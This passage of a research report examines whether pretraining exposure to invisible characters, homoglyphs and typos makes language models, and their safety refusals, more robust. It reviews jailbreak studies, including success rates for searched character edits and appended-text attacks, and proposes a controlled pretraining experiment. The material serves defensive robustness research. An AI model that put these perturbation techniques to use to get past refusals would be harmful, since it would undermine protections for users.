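Exposure alone gave no protection. It may have helped once steering used what the model had learned, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference between 46% and 38.5% is 15 requests out of 200, which could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the model trained on toxic data more than the other model. Its next-token loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the other model. A model that writes less coherently may produce fewer harmful answers for that reason alone.

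*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. Some models trained only on safe text. Others also trained on harmful web text that the researchers had rewritten to explain the danger or turned into refusals, starting at different points in training. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Under optimised attacks, when a model started training on the rewritten text made no noticeable difference unless the researchers used a generation method that relied on warning tags from the training data to discard dangerous continuations.

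*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), on which that study builds, reported that combining filtering, rewritten text, refusals and warning tags lowered attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. This is a much larger effect than Li, Chen and colleagues obtained from raw toxic posts. The two studies used different models and attacks, but the comparison fits the view that harmful text helps most when the training data also shows how to respond to it.

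By analogy, perturbed text in pre-training might make later safety training more effective without making the model safer by itself. No experiment has yet tested this for invisible characters or homoglyphs.

### Random changes and chosen ones

Most tests of typos measure how often a model fails on a random change. An attacker needs only one change that works. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, defined worst-case error accordingly. If B(x) is the set of permitted changes to an input x with correct answer y, the two kinds of error for a model f are

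random error = P[f(x′) ≠ y], with x′ drawn at random from B(x),

worst-case error = P[f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in B(x)].

A model can have a low error rate on random changes but a high error rate in the worst case. If each random change to a request has an independent 1% chance of defeating a refusal, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request, which raised OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5% before consistency training. After consistency training, the rate was 0% with the output-based loss and 1.0% with representation matching, although the training data contained no character edits. The model trained only on harmless prompts gave unsafe answers to 26.5% of the requests, more than the original model.

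This is some of the best evidence for transfer between kinds of perturbation. It also fits Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models process unusual splits as misspellings. But both changes break words into unfamiliar tokens, so they are more closely related than, say, typos and reorderings.

Deliberately chosen character edits were far more damaging. The table shows attack success against the original and trained models for two attacks, one that searches for harmful character edits and one that appends text to the request.

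| Model | Attack | No training | Outputs | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Character edits | 50.0% | 41.6% | 46.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Added text | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Character edits | 48.0% | 17.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Added text | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Character edits | 8.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Added text | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |

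The OLMo model that withstood eight random edits almost perfectly still failed on more than 40% of requests when a search chose the edits. The search could make up to 20 edits, so the larger number may explain part of the difference. Output-based training also made two of the three models more vulnerable to added text. Representation matching made all three less vulnerable to added text, but it made Gemma more vulnerable to character edits.

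### Why worst-case robustness can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning to withstand deliberately chosen changes can take far more examples than learning the task. In their simplest case, each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Each number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other (or the reverse), with random noise of size roughly d^(1/4). A single number is weak evidence of the class, but a classifier that adds up all d numbers, with the right signs, is reliable. One training example is enough to learn such a classifier with an error of at most 1%.

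Now let an attacker move every number by a small amount ε. Random movements would mostly cancel out, but the attacker can move each number in the direction that hurts the classifier most. A classifier learned from n examples gives each number a weight that is wrong by about σ/√n. The attacker gains roughly ε × d × σ/√n from these errors, while the true signal is about d. To keep the signal larger, the classifier needs

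n > ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d,

apart from constant factors. With ε fixed and d = 10,000, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to √d = 100. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better.

They found similar gaps in image recognition. A model trained to resist attacks classified 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. Much of its resistance did not carry over to new images. More training data is not guaranteed to help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) recounts an earlier proof that it can widen the performance gap between a model trained to resist attacks and a standard one.

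The proof does not apply directly to text, where an attacker makes a few discrete changes instead of many tiny ones. A second case in the same paper may be closer to text. If every number in the original data is +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each altered number to the nearer of the two values needs no extra data. Normalization does much the same when it maps a homoglyph back to the usual letter.

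### Predictive but fragile features

Another explanation for worst-case failures relies less on missing data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary training data contains patterns that predict the right answer but are easy for an attacker to reverse. Let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in an input x, and let the correct label y be +1 or −1. The pattern is useful if the average of y × f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst permitted change to each input. Standard training rewards a model for using any useful pattern, whether or not it is robust.

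In one experiment, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard model would mistake it for another class, for example a dog for a cat, and then labelled it as that other class. All the labels looked wrong to a person, yet a new model trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class.

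Something similar could explain why refusals are fragile. In ordinary safety training, a dangerous word almost always appears as the same token, so that token predicts very well when to refuse, and training never penalises a model for relying on it. More ordinary data would only reinforce this reliance, while training on perturbed harmful requests would break it. This fits the finding that OLMo needed harmful prompts in its consistency training, although nobody has shown that its refusals depended on single tokens.

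Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all such failures have this cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit one model's blind spots rather than patterns in the data. Better data should help against attacks that exploit shared patterns, but it may do little about blind spots that arise by accident in a single training run.

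Both kinds seem to occur in language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, three pre-trained on each of 25 data collections. The three models for each collection differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The researchers applied the same safety training to each model in two separate runs, then tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts worked, where 1 means perfect agreement.

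| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Models from different runs largely agreed, as one would expect if they had learned the same fragile patterns, though some of the agreement arises because certain requests are easier to refuse. Changing both the data and the run lowered agreement only slightly more than changing the run alone. Of 91 templates for disguising a request, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from another run on the same data in only 27% of cases.

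Data had more influence on how often a model failed, accounting for about 49% of the variation in the overall failure rate, though the margin of error runs from 12% to 70%. Differences between pre-training runs on the same data accounted for another 32%. Better training data might therefore lower a model's average failure rate, but which attacks still work would be largely down to chance. If a study compares only one model with more exposure and one with less, a difference due to luck can easily look like an effect of the data.

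### Model size and the attacker's budget

If the capability hypothesis is right, larger models should resist attacks better even when their training data is the same. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this with Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same public text collection. They fine-tuned versions with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six classification tasks and attacked them by adding optimised text to the input. They counted only inputs that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so differences in ordinary accuracy could not distort the comparison.

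Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack nearly always succeeded against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. In a separate test with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, larger ones refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from safety training.

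Adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and trains it on the attacked examples with the right labels, improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size. On several tasks, five rounds lowered attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Adversarial training is the most favourable form of exposure, because its examples target the model's current weaknesses and come with correct answers, while web text does neither.

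Training on random examples was a poor substitute for training on optimised attacks. Training small models on inputs with random tokens added reduced the optimised attack's success rate only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. After training on attacks at the end of the input, large models kept most of their protection when the added text came slightly earlier, but no model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning.

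Attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computation, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. At every model size studied, when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep up by less than doubling their own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of much larger models might eventually have the advantage. The study did not test attackers limited to imperceptible changes, but defenders could do better against them because they have fewer options than attackers who can add any text.

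## How the hypothesis could be tested

The evidence so far includes neither a count of how often perturbed text occurs in a real training corpus nor an experiment that varies the amount during pre-training. Public search tools now make the count easy, but the experiment would take several thousand hours of GPU time.

### Counting invisible characters

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine that counts exact strings in very large text collections. It indexes raw UTF-8 bytes, so a researcher can search for a "t", a zero-width joiner and an "h" in a row. An older tool, infini-gram, has indexes of all the training text of several OLMo 2 models, but it is less suitable because it converts each query to tokens and finds only matches at token boundaries. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, a search for "a" counts one token rather than every occurrence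 of the letter.

infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists indexes of the Pile, seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025, and DCLM-baseline, a filtered web collection of 16.7 terabytes. Judging by the sizes of the older tool's indexes, DCLM-baseline makes up about 95% of OLMo 2's main pre-training mixture. A count there is therefore close to a count of what OLMo 2 trained on. Comparing it with the unfiltered snapshots would also give a rough idea of how much corpus cleaning removes.

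The 52 upper- and lower-case English letters form 2,704 pairs, and each pair needs one query per invisible character. Short queries take up to 0.4 seconds, so one character takes about 18 minutes. Li and colleagues displayed 235 control and format characters in three kinds of software and found 130 that were invisible, which provides a starting list. Counting all 130 would take about 39 hours. The list omits the variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks, and the right-to-left override used in reorderings, so a researcher would have to add those.

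A raw count mostly measures legitimate uses, so the neighbouring letters matter. *Data interference* breaks down a single kiss emoji into eight characters, including three joiners and a variation selector. Ordinary corpus software is little help with such text. One program counted nine words in a test sentence where a person would count eight, and two others counted 13. A useful count would report separately how often a character occurs between English letters, inside emoji, between Persian or Indic letters, and elsewhere.

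Some invisible characters between English letters are also there by accident. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, examined which characters made Qwen3.8's tokenizer fall back on raw bytes. In GitHub code, 39% of the cases were control characters, mostly from text in an old Windows encoding that software had decoded wrongly. The same error turns the curly apostrophe in "don't" into an invisible character between "n" and "t". Such cases do expose the model to invisible characters, but they should be counted separately because the character replaces a visible mark.

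The count should use the text the model trained on, after any normalization. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes such a check, in which many of a vocabulary's 131,072 tokens never occurred in the corpus. Normalization had erased Windows line endings and tab indentation, so the tokens for these were among those missing.

For models with secret training data, Zhang and colleagues estimated exposure from the lengths of the input embeddings. Their baseline for zero exposure was the set of vocabulary rows that no text can select. In all four models they examined, only the 13 byte values that valid UTF-8 cannot contain looked untrained. The byte F3, which begins most variation selectors, looked trained even though it never occurred in their 540-megabyte sample of public text. In Qwen3.8-27B, the embeddings for F3 and its two neighbours had lengths of 0.70 to 0.95, compared with 0.23 for the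 baseline rows. An untrained first byte is therefore unlikely to explain why current models struggle with variation selectors. The method estimates exposure only to within an order of magnitude, and it cannot show which characters the bytes came from.

### Counting look-alikes and misspellings

To count homoglyphs, a program can scan a sample of the corpus for words that mix scripts, excluding ordinary cases such as "μm", where a Greek letter precedes a Latin one. This scan will miss words written entirely in the wrong script, such as the Cyrillic string "сору", which looks like the English word "copy". *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) reports that look-alike errors in scanned documents tend to produce words that are wholly Latin or wholly Cyrillic. The program should therefore also look for Cyrillic words made only of look-alikes in otherwise English sentences.

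Misspellings are harder to count. *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019) found that spell checkers scored only about 0.5 on real typos, on a scale where 1 means finding every error and raising no false alarms. Searching for known misspellings avoids the false alarms but misses the rest of the typos. The Wikipedia collection by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues contains 9,370 English misspellings. A researcher could count each one with a space on both sides, so that "teh" does not match inside longer words, and divide by the count of the correct spelling. This would give a rate for common typos, which is enough to compare corpora.

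### Testing existing open models against the counts

Several models with published training data also come with checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints each from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and two other models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo versions from before and after each stage of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives token and document counts for the sources of one of its later training stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major training stage of a 16-billion-parameter model, along with the model's data mixtures.

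Using counts of each invisible character in a model's training data, a researcher could insert common, rare and absent ones at the same places in the same English sentences. If exposure matters, characters that often occurred inside English words in training should do less damage. This test keeps the model fixed, unlike comparisons between released models.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) sorted test characters into tiers by how often they occurred in training, from common characters to ones that never occurred. The unseen characters were mostly rare Chinese characters that take four bytes, while characters in the other tiers take three. Because rarity and byte length changed together, the effect of exposure would be impossible to separate from that of tokenization. A test of invisible characters should compare only those that produce the same number of bytes and tokens.

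### Persian as a natural experiment

Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, so a model trained on Persian has had plenty of exposure to it between letters. The zero-width space has almost the same UTF-8 encoding (E2 80 8B instead of E2 80 8C) but is not used in Persian spelling.

The test would insert each character at random places inside words, in both languages. If C is the resulting drop in a model's score, the quantity of interest is

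G = [C(space) − C(non-joiner)] in Persian − [C(space) − C(non-joiner)] in English.

The exposure hypothesis predicts that G is above zero, because the non-joiner should do less harm than the space in Persian but not in English. Subtracting the English difference removes any advantage the non-joiner has regardless of language.

Some of the confounds can be controlled. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025) explains that the non-joiner usually changes the shapes of the letters around it. Readers would therefore notice many insertions, but not those after letters such as "ر" and "د", which never connect to the next letter. The tokenizer may also give the non-joiner its own token and split the space into bytes. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8's tokenizer produces byte tokens for 1.9% of Persian text but 0.2% of Arabic, and the non-joiner is a plausible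 cause. A fair test needs a model that encodes both characters in the same number of tokens.

Data cleaning may have removed most of the exposure. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) found the non-joiner in 38% of the responses in a collection of Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan, and recommends replacing it with a space before tokenization. A developer who followed this advice would train a model on Persian text with hardly any non-joiners.

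The zero-width non-joiner's function is harder to control for. It separates parts of words, so a model may have learned to use it, and a misplaced one could cause more errors than a meaningless character would. Persian writers also use it inconsistently. According to *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT* (2020), official rules exist but few people follow them, and on many phones the non-joiner key is next to the space bar. Training text therefore contains the same words with a non-joiner, with a space and with neither. A model may learn much more from this variation than from the same number of stray characters in English.

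Persian has natural homoglyphs too. The Arabic and Persian versions of the letter kaf look the same in the middle of a word but have different codes, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) notes that corpora may mix them. In the Dari collection, such look-alikes caused a keyword search to miss all 442 responses that mentioned the closure of schools. If exposure in training makes models less vulnerable, swapping these letters should harm a model less than swapping Latin and Cyrillic letters in English.

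Existing Persian results are suggestive at best. *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024) reports that version 3 of ParsBERT, a Persian relative of BERT, handles non-joiners, while a competing model improved only after the researchers removed them. In *H-Net++*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025) trained several models on the same Persian corpus, where non-joiners were common in every genre. On text with a mix of non-joiner errors, look-alike letters, missing vowel marks and reordered words, a model with an ordinary subword tokenizer scored 45.3% and a byte-level model scored 61.2%. Exposure cannot explain that gap, which favours the tokenization view. The byte-level model was more than twice as large, but mT5-small, a subword model about as large as the byte-level one, scored only 49.8%, though its pre-training data was different.

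### A precedent for controlled corruption

Researchers can't set the amount of exposure in a natural experiment, so they have to train models themselves. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed that this is feasible at small scale in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, which tested whether briefly training a model on artificial sequences first makes later training less sensitive to noisy data. The sequences came from 1,000 small neural networks with random, untrained weights.

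After the warm-up, they pre-trained models on web text in which random tokens replaced a fixed share of the training sequences. They compared the method with warm-ups on random tokens, nested brackets and ordinary text, using three random seeds per condition. The table shows the next-token loss on clean text for models with 160 million parameters (lower is better).

| Random sequences in training | No warm-up | Warm-up |
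|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.603 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.628 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.681 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.761 |

The benefit grew with the amount of noise, and the other warm-ups helped less. At 15% noise, models with a billion parameters needed 49% fewer tokens of later training to reach the same loss after a warm-up of 65 million tokens.

Guo and colleagues tested the loss only on clean text, so the study does not show whether noisy training helps with noisy input. Its design is still useful to follow, with fixed doses, repeated runs and controls for extra training. Without the warm-up, corrupted tokens in models trained on noise attended more and more to other corrupted tokens, so an experiment on exposure should scatter its perturbed words through clean text.

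### A controlled pre-training experiment

The design below is a proposal made for this report, and nobody has run it. Each model has a billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens of English web text, or about 15 billion words. The data conditions differ only in the perturbed words.

| Dose | Perturbed words | Kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| Low | 10,000 | One, or eight |
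| Medium | 1 million | One, or eight |
| High | 100 million | One, or eight |

This makes seven data conditions. Training on each condition with two tokenizers (subword and byte-level) and three random seeds per tokenizer takes 7 × 2 × 3 = 42 runs. The high dose contains about ten times as many altered words as Kojima and colleagues used in their continued pre-training.

The eight kinds could be zero-width spaces, non-joiners, soft hyphens, Cyrillic homoglyphs, backspace deletions, added accents, dropped letters and repeated letters. Each would get an eighth of the dose, so total exposure would be the same as with one kind. The one-kind conditions should use a different kind for each of the three seeds, for example zero-width spaces, homoglyphs and dropped letters. Otherwise, an advantage for eight kinds might only mean that the single kind was a poor choice.

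Four other kinds of text change appear only in testing. Word joiners (another invisible character) and Greek homoglyphs closely resemble kinds in the training data. Reorderings and random variation selectors do not, so they are the harder test of transfer.

Several details could spoil the comparison:

- The base text must contain none of the tested invisible characters or homoglyphs, or the "none" condition is not really zero. Natural typos are impossible to remove completely, so the doses of visible errors come on top of an unknown background.
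- Every byte of the held-out characters must occur somewhere in the base text, for instance in flag emoji. If F3 never occurred, the selector test would measure an untrained embedding instead of transfer.
- Total tokens must match between data conditions with the same tokenizer. Perturbed words take more tokens, perhaps four extra each, which would add 2% at the high dose. Removing a little clean text compensates for this.
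- The two tokenizers should receive the same text, which means far more tokens for the byte-level models.

All models then go through the same post-training, with instructions, answers and refusals in ordinary encoding. Testing the models before and after shows what post-training adds without further exposure to imperceptible text changes.

### What it would cost

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one subword run needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish a run in about 83 hours, so the 21 subword runs would take about 1,750 GPU-hours.

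That speed assumes well-optimised software. Guo and colleagues needed about 22 hours on one H200 GPU to train a billion-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens. At that rate, training on 20 billion tokens would take about 270 hours, and all 21 runs would take about 5,600 hours.

The byte-level half needs more compute. In the sample by Zhang and colleagues, a token of English web text covered about 4.4 bytes, so a plain byte-level model must process about 4.4 times as many units. Even at the faster speed, 21 such runs would take about 7,700 GPU-hours, not counting the extra attention computation for longer inputs. Grouping bytes into patches would reduce the compute but bring back some of the boundaries that the comparison is meant to remove.

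A sensible first step would be a pilot using models with 160 million parameters. Guo and colleagues trained models of that size in about an hour each, so all 21 subword runs would fit into a day on one GPU, with the doses scaled down to match.

### What each view predicts

Testing the capability view requires models of different ability, which the 42 runs seem not to provide. Checkpoints saved during training partly solve this problem, because in the "none" condition a model improves on clean text throughout training while its direct exposure to the tested characters stays at zero.

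| Factor | Exposure | Tokenization | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Losses shrink as the dose rises, then level off | Dose helps byte-level models more than subword ones | Little effect among models equally good on clean text |
| Diversity at equal dose | Eight kinds protect more widely than one | Little effect | Little effect |
| Held-out kinds | Eight kinds help more than one, if the strong claim is right | Byte-level models lose less, even at zero dose | Models do nearly as well as on trained kinds, and improve with general ability |
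| Tokenizer | Little difference at equal dose | Large difference at every dose | Little difference at equal clean performance |
| Post-training on clean text | Differences between doses remain | Differences between tokenizers remain | Losses shrink in every condition |

The frequency claim would be wrong for models of this size if raising the dose 10,000-fold left losses on the trained kinds unchanged with both tokenizers. The strong diversity claim would be wrong if training on eight kinds gave no better results on the held-out kinds than training on one. The first claim could hold up while the second fails, as in the older translation experiments.

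It would count against the tokenization view if subword and byte-level models with similar clean scores lost the same amount at every dose. Tokenizer and dose may both matter. In that case, if loss is disturbance times sensitivity, as the exposure side's reply assumes, the high dose should cut losses by the same proportion with either tokenizer. A much smaller proportional cut in the subword models would mean that ordinary tokens make the pattern harder to learn.

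The capability view would look weak if models in the "none" condition kept improving on clean text but not on perturbed text, while exposed models with the same clean loss did well on both. Its defenders could still argue that models with a billion parameters are too small to test it.

Three seeds per condition are enough to detect only large effects. If runs of the same condition have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap under 8 points could easily be due to chance. Comparing all nine eight-kind runs with all nine one-kind runs for a given tokenizer lowers the standard error to about 2.4 points.

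### Telling the three failures apart

A single accuracy score would mix misreading, poor answering and unsafe behaviour. To measure reading, a researcher can take a passage with one perturbed word and compute

R = L(following clean text | perturbed word) − L(following clean text | original word),

where L is the next-token loss. If R is near zero, the model has recovered what it needs from the word. This works on base models and doesn't penalise them for imitating errors. After post-training, the models can also write out a clean copy of each passage.

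To test answering, researchers could compare the model's accuracy on perturbed questions that it copied correctly with its accuracy on the clean versions of the same questions. To test safety, they could check whether the model refuses perturbed harmful requests that it copied correctly as often as it refuses the originals. Harmless requests with the same perturbations would show whether the model refuses any text that looks odd. The safety test should include both random perturbations and ones chosen by an attacker's search.

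### What small models cannot settle

The small models may be too weak for some of these tests. The billion-parameter models that Guo and colleagues trained on clean text without a warm-up scored about 63% on a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. Training on 20 billion tokens would help, but arithmetic problems full of selectors would still be far too hard. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model like DeepSeek-Reasoner reads such text through general skill. A small model's learned refusals may also be too shallow to represent a large model's.

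The results may also not carry over to larger corpora, because a million perturbed words are one in 15,000 in this experiment but about one in 11 million in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They carry over directly if models learn from the absolute number of examples, but would overstate the effect of web text if the share matters because later training overwrites rare patterns. Repeating the medium dose with four times as much clean text would give a first indication of whether the number or the share matters.
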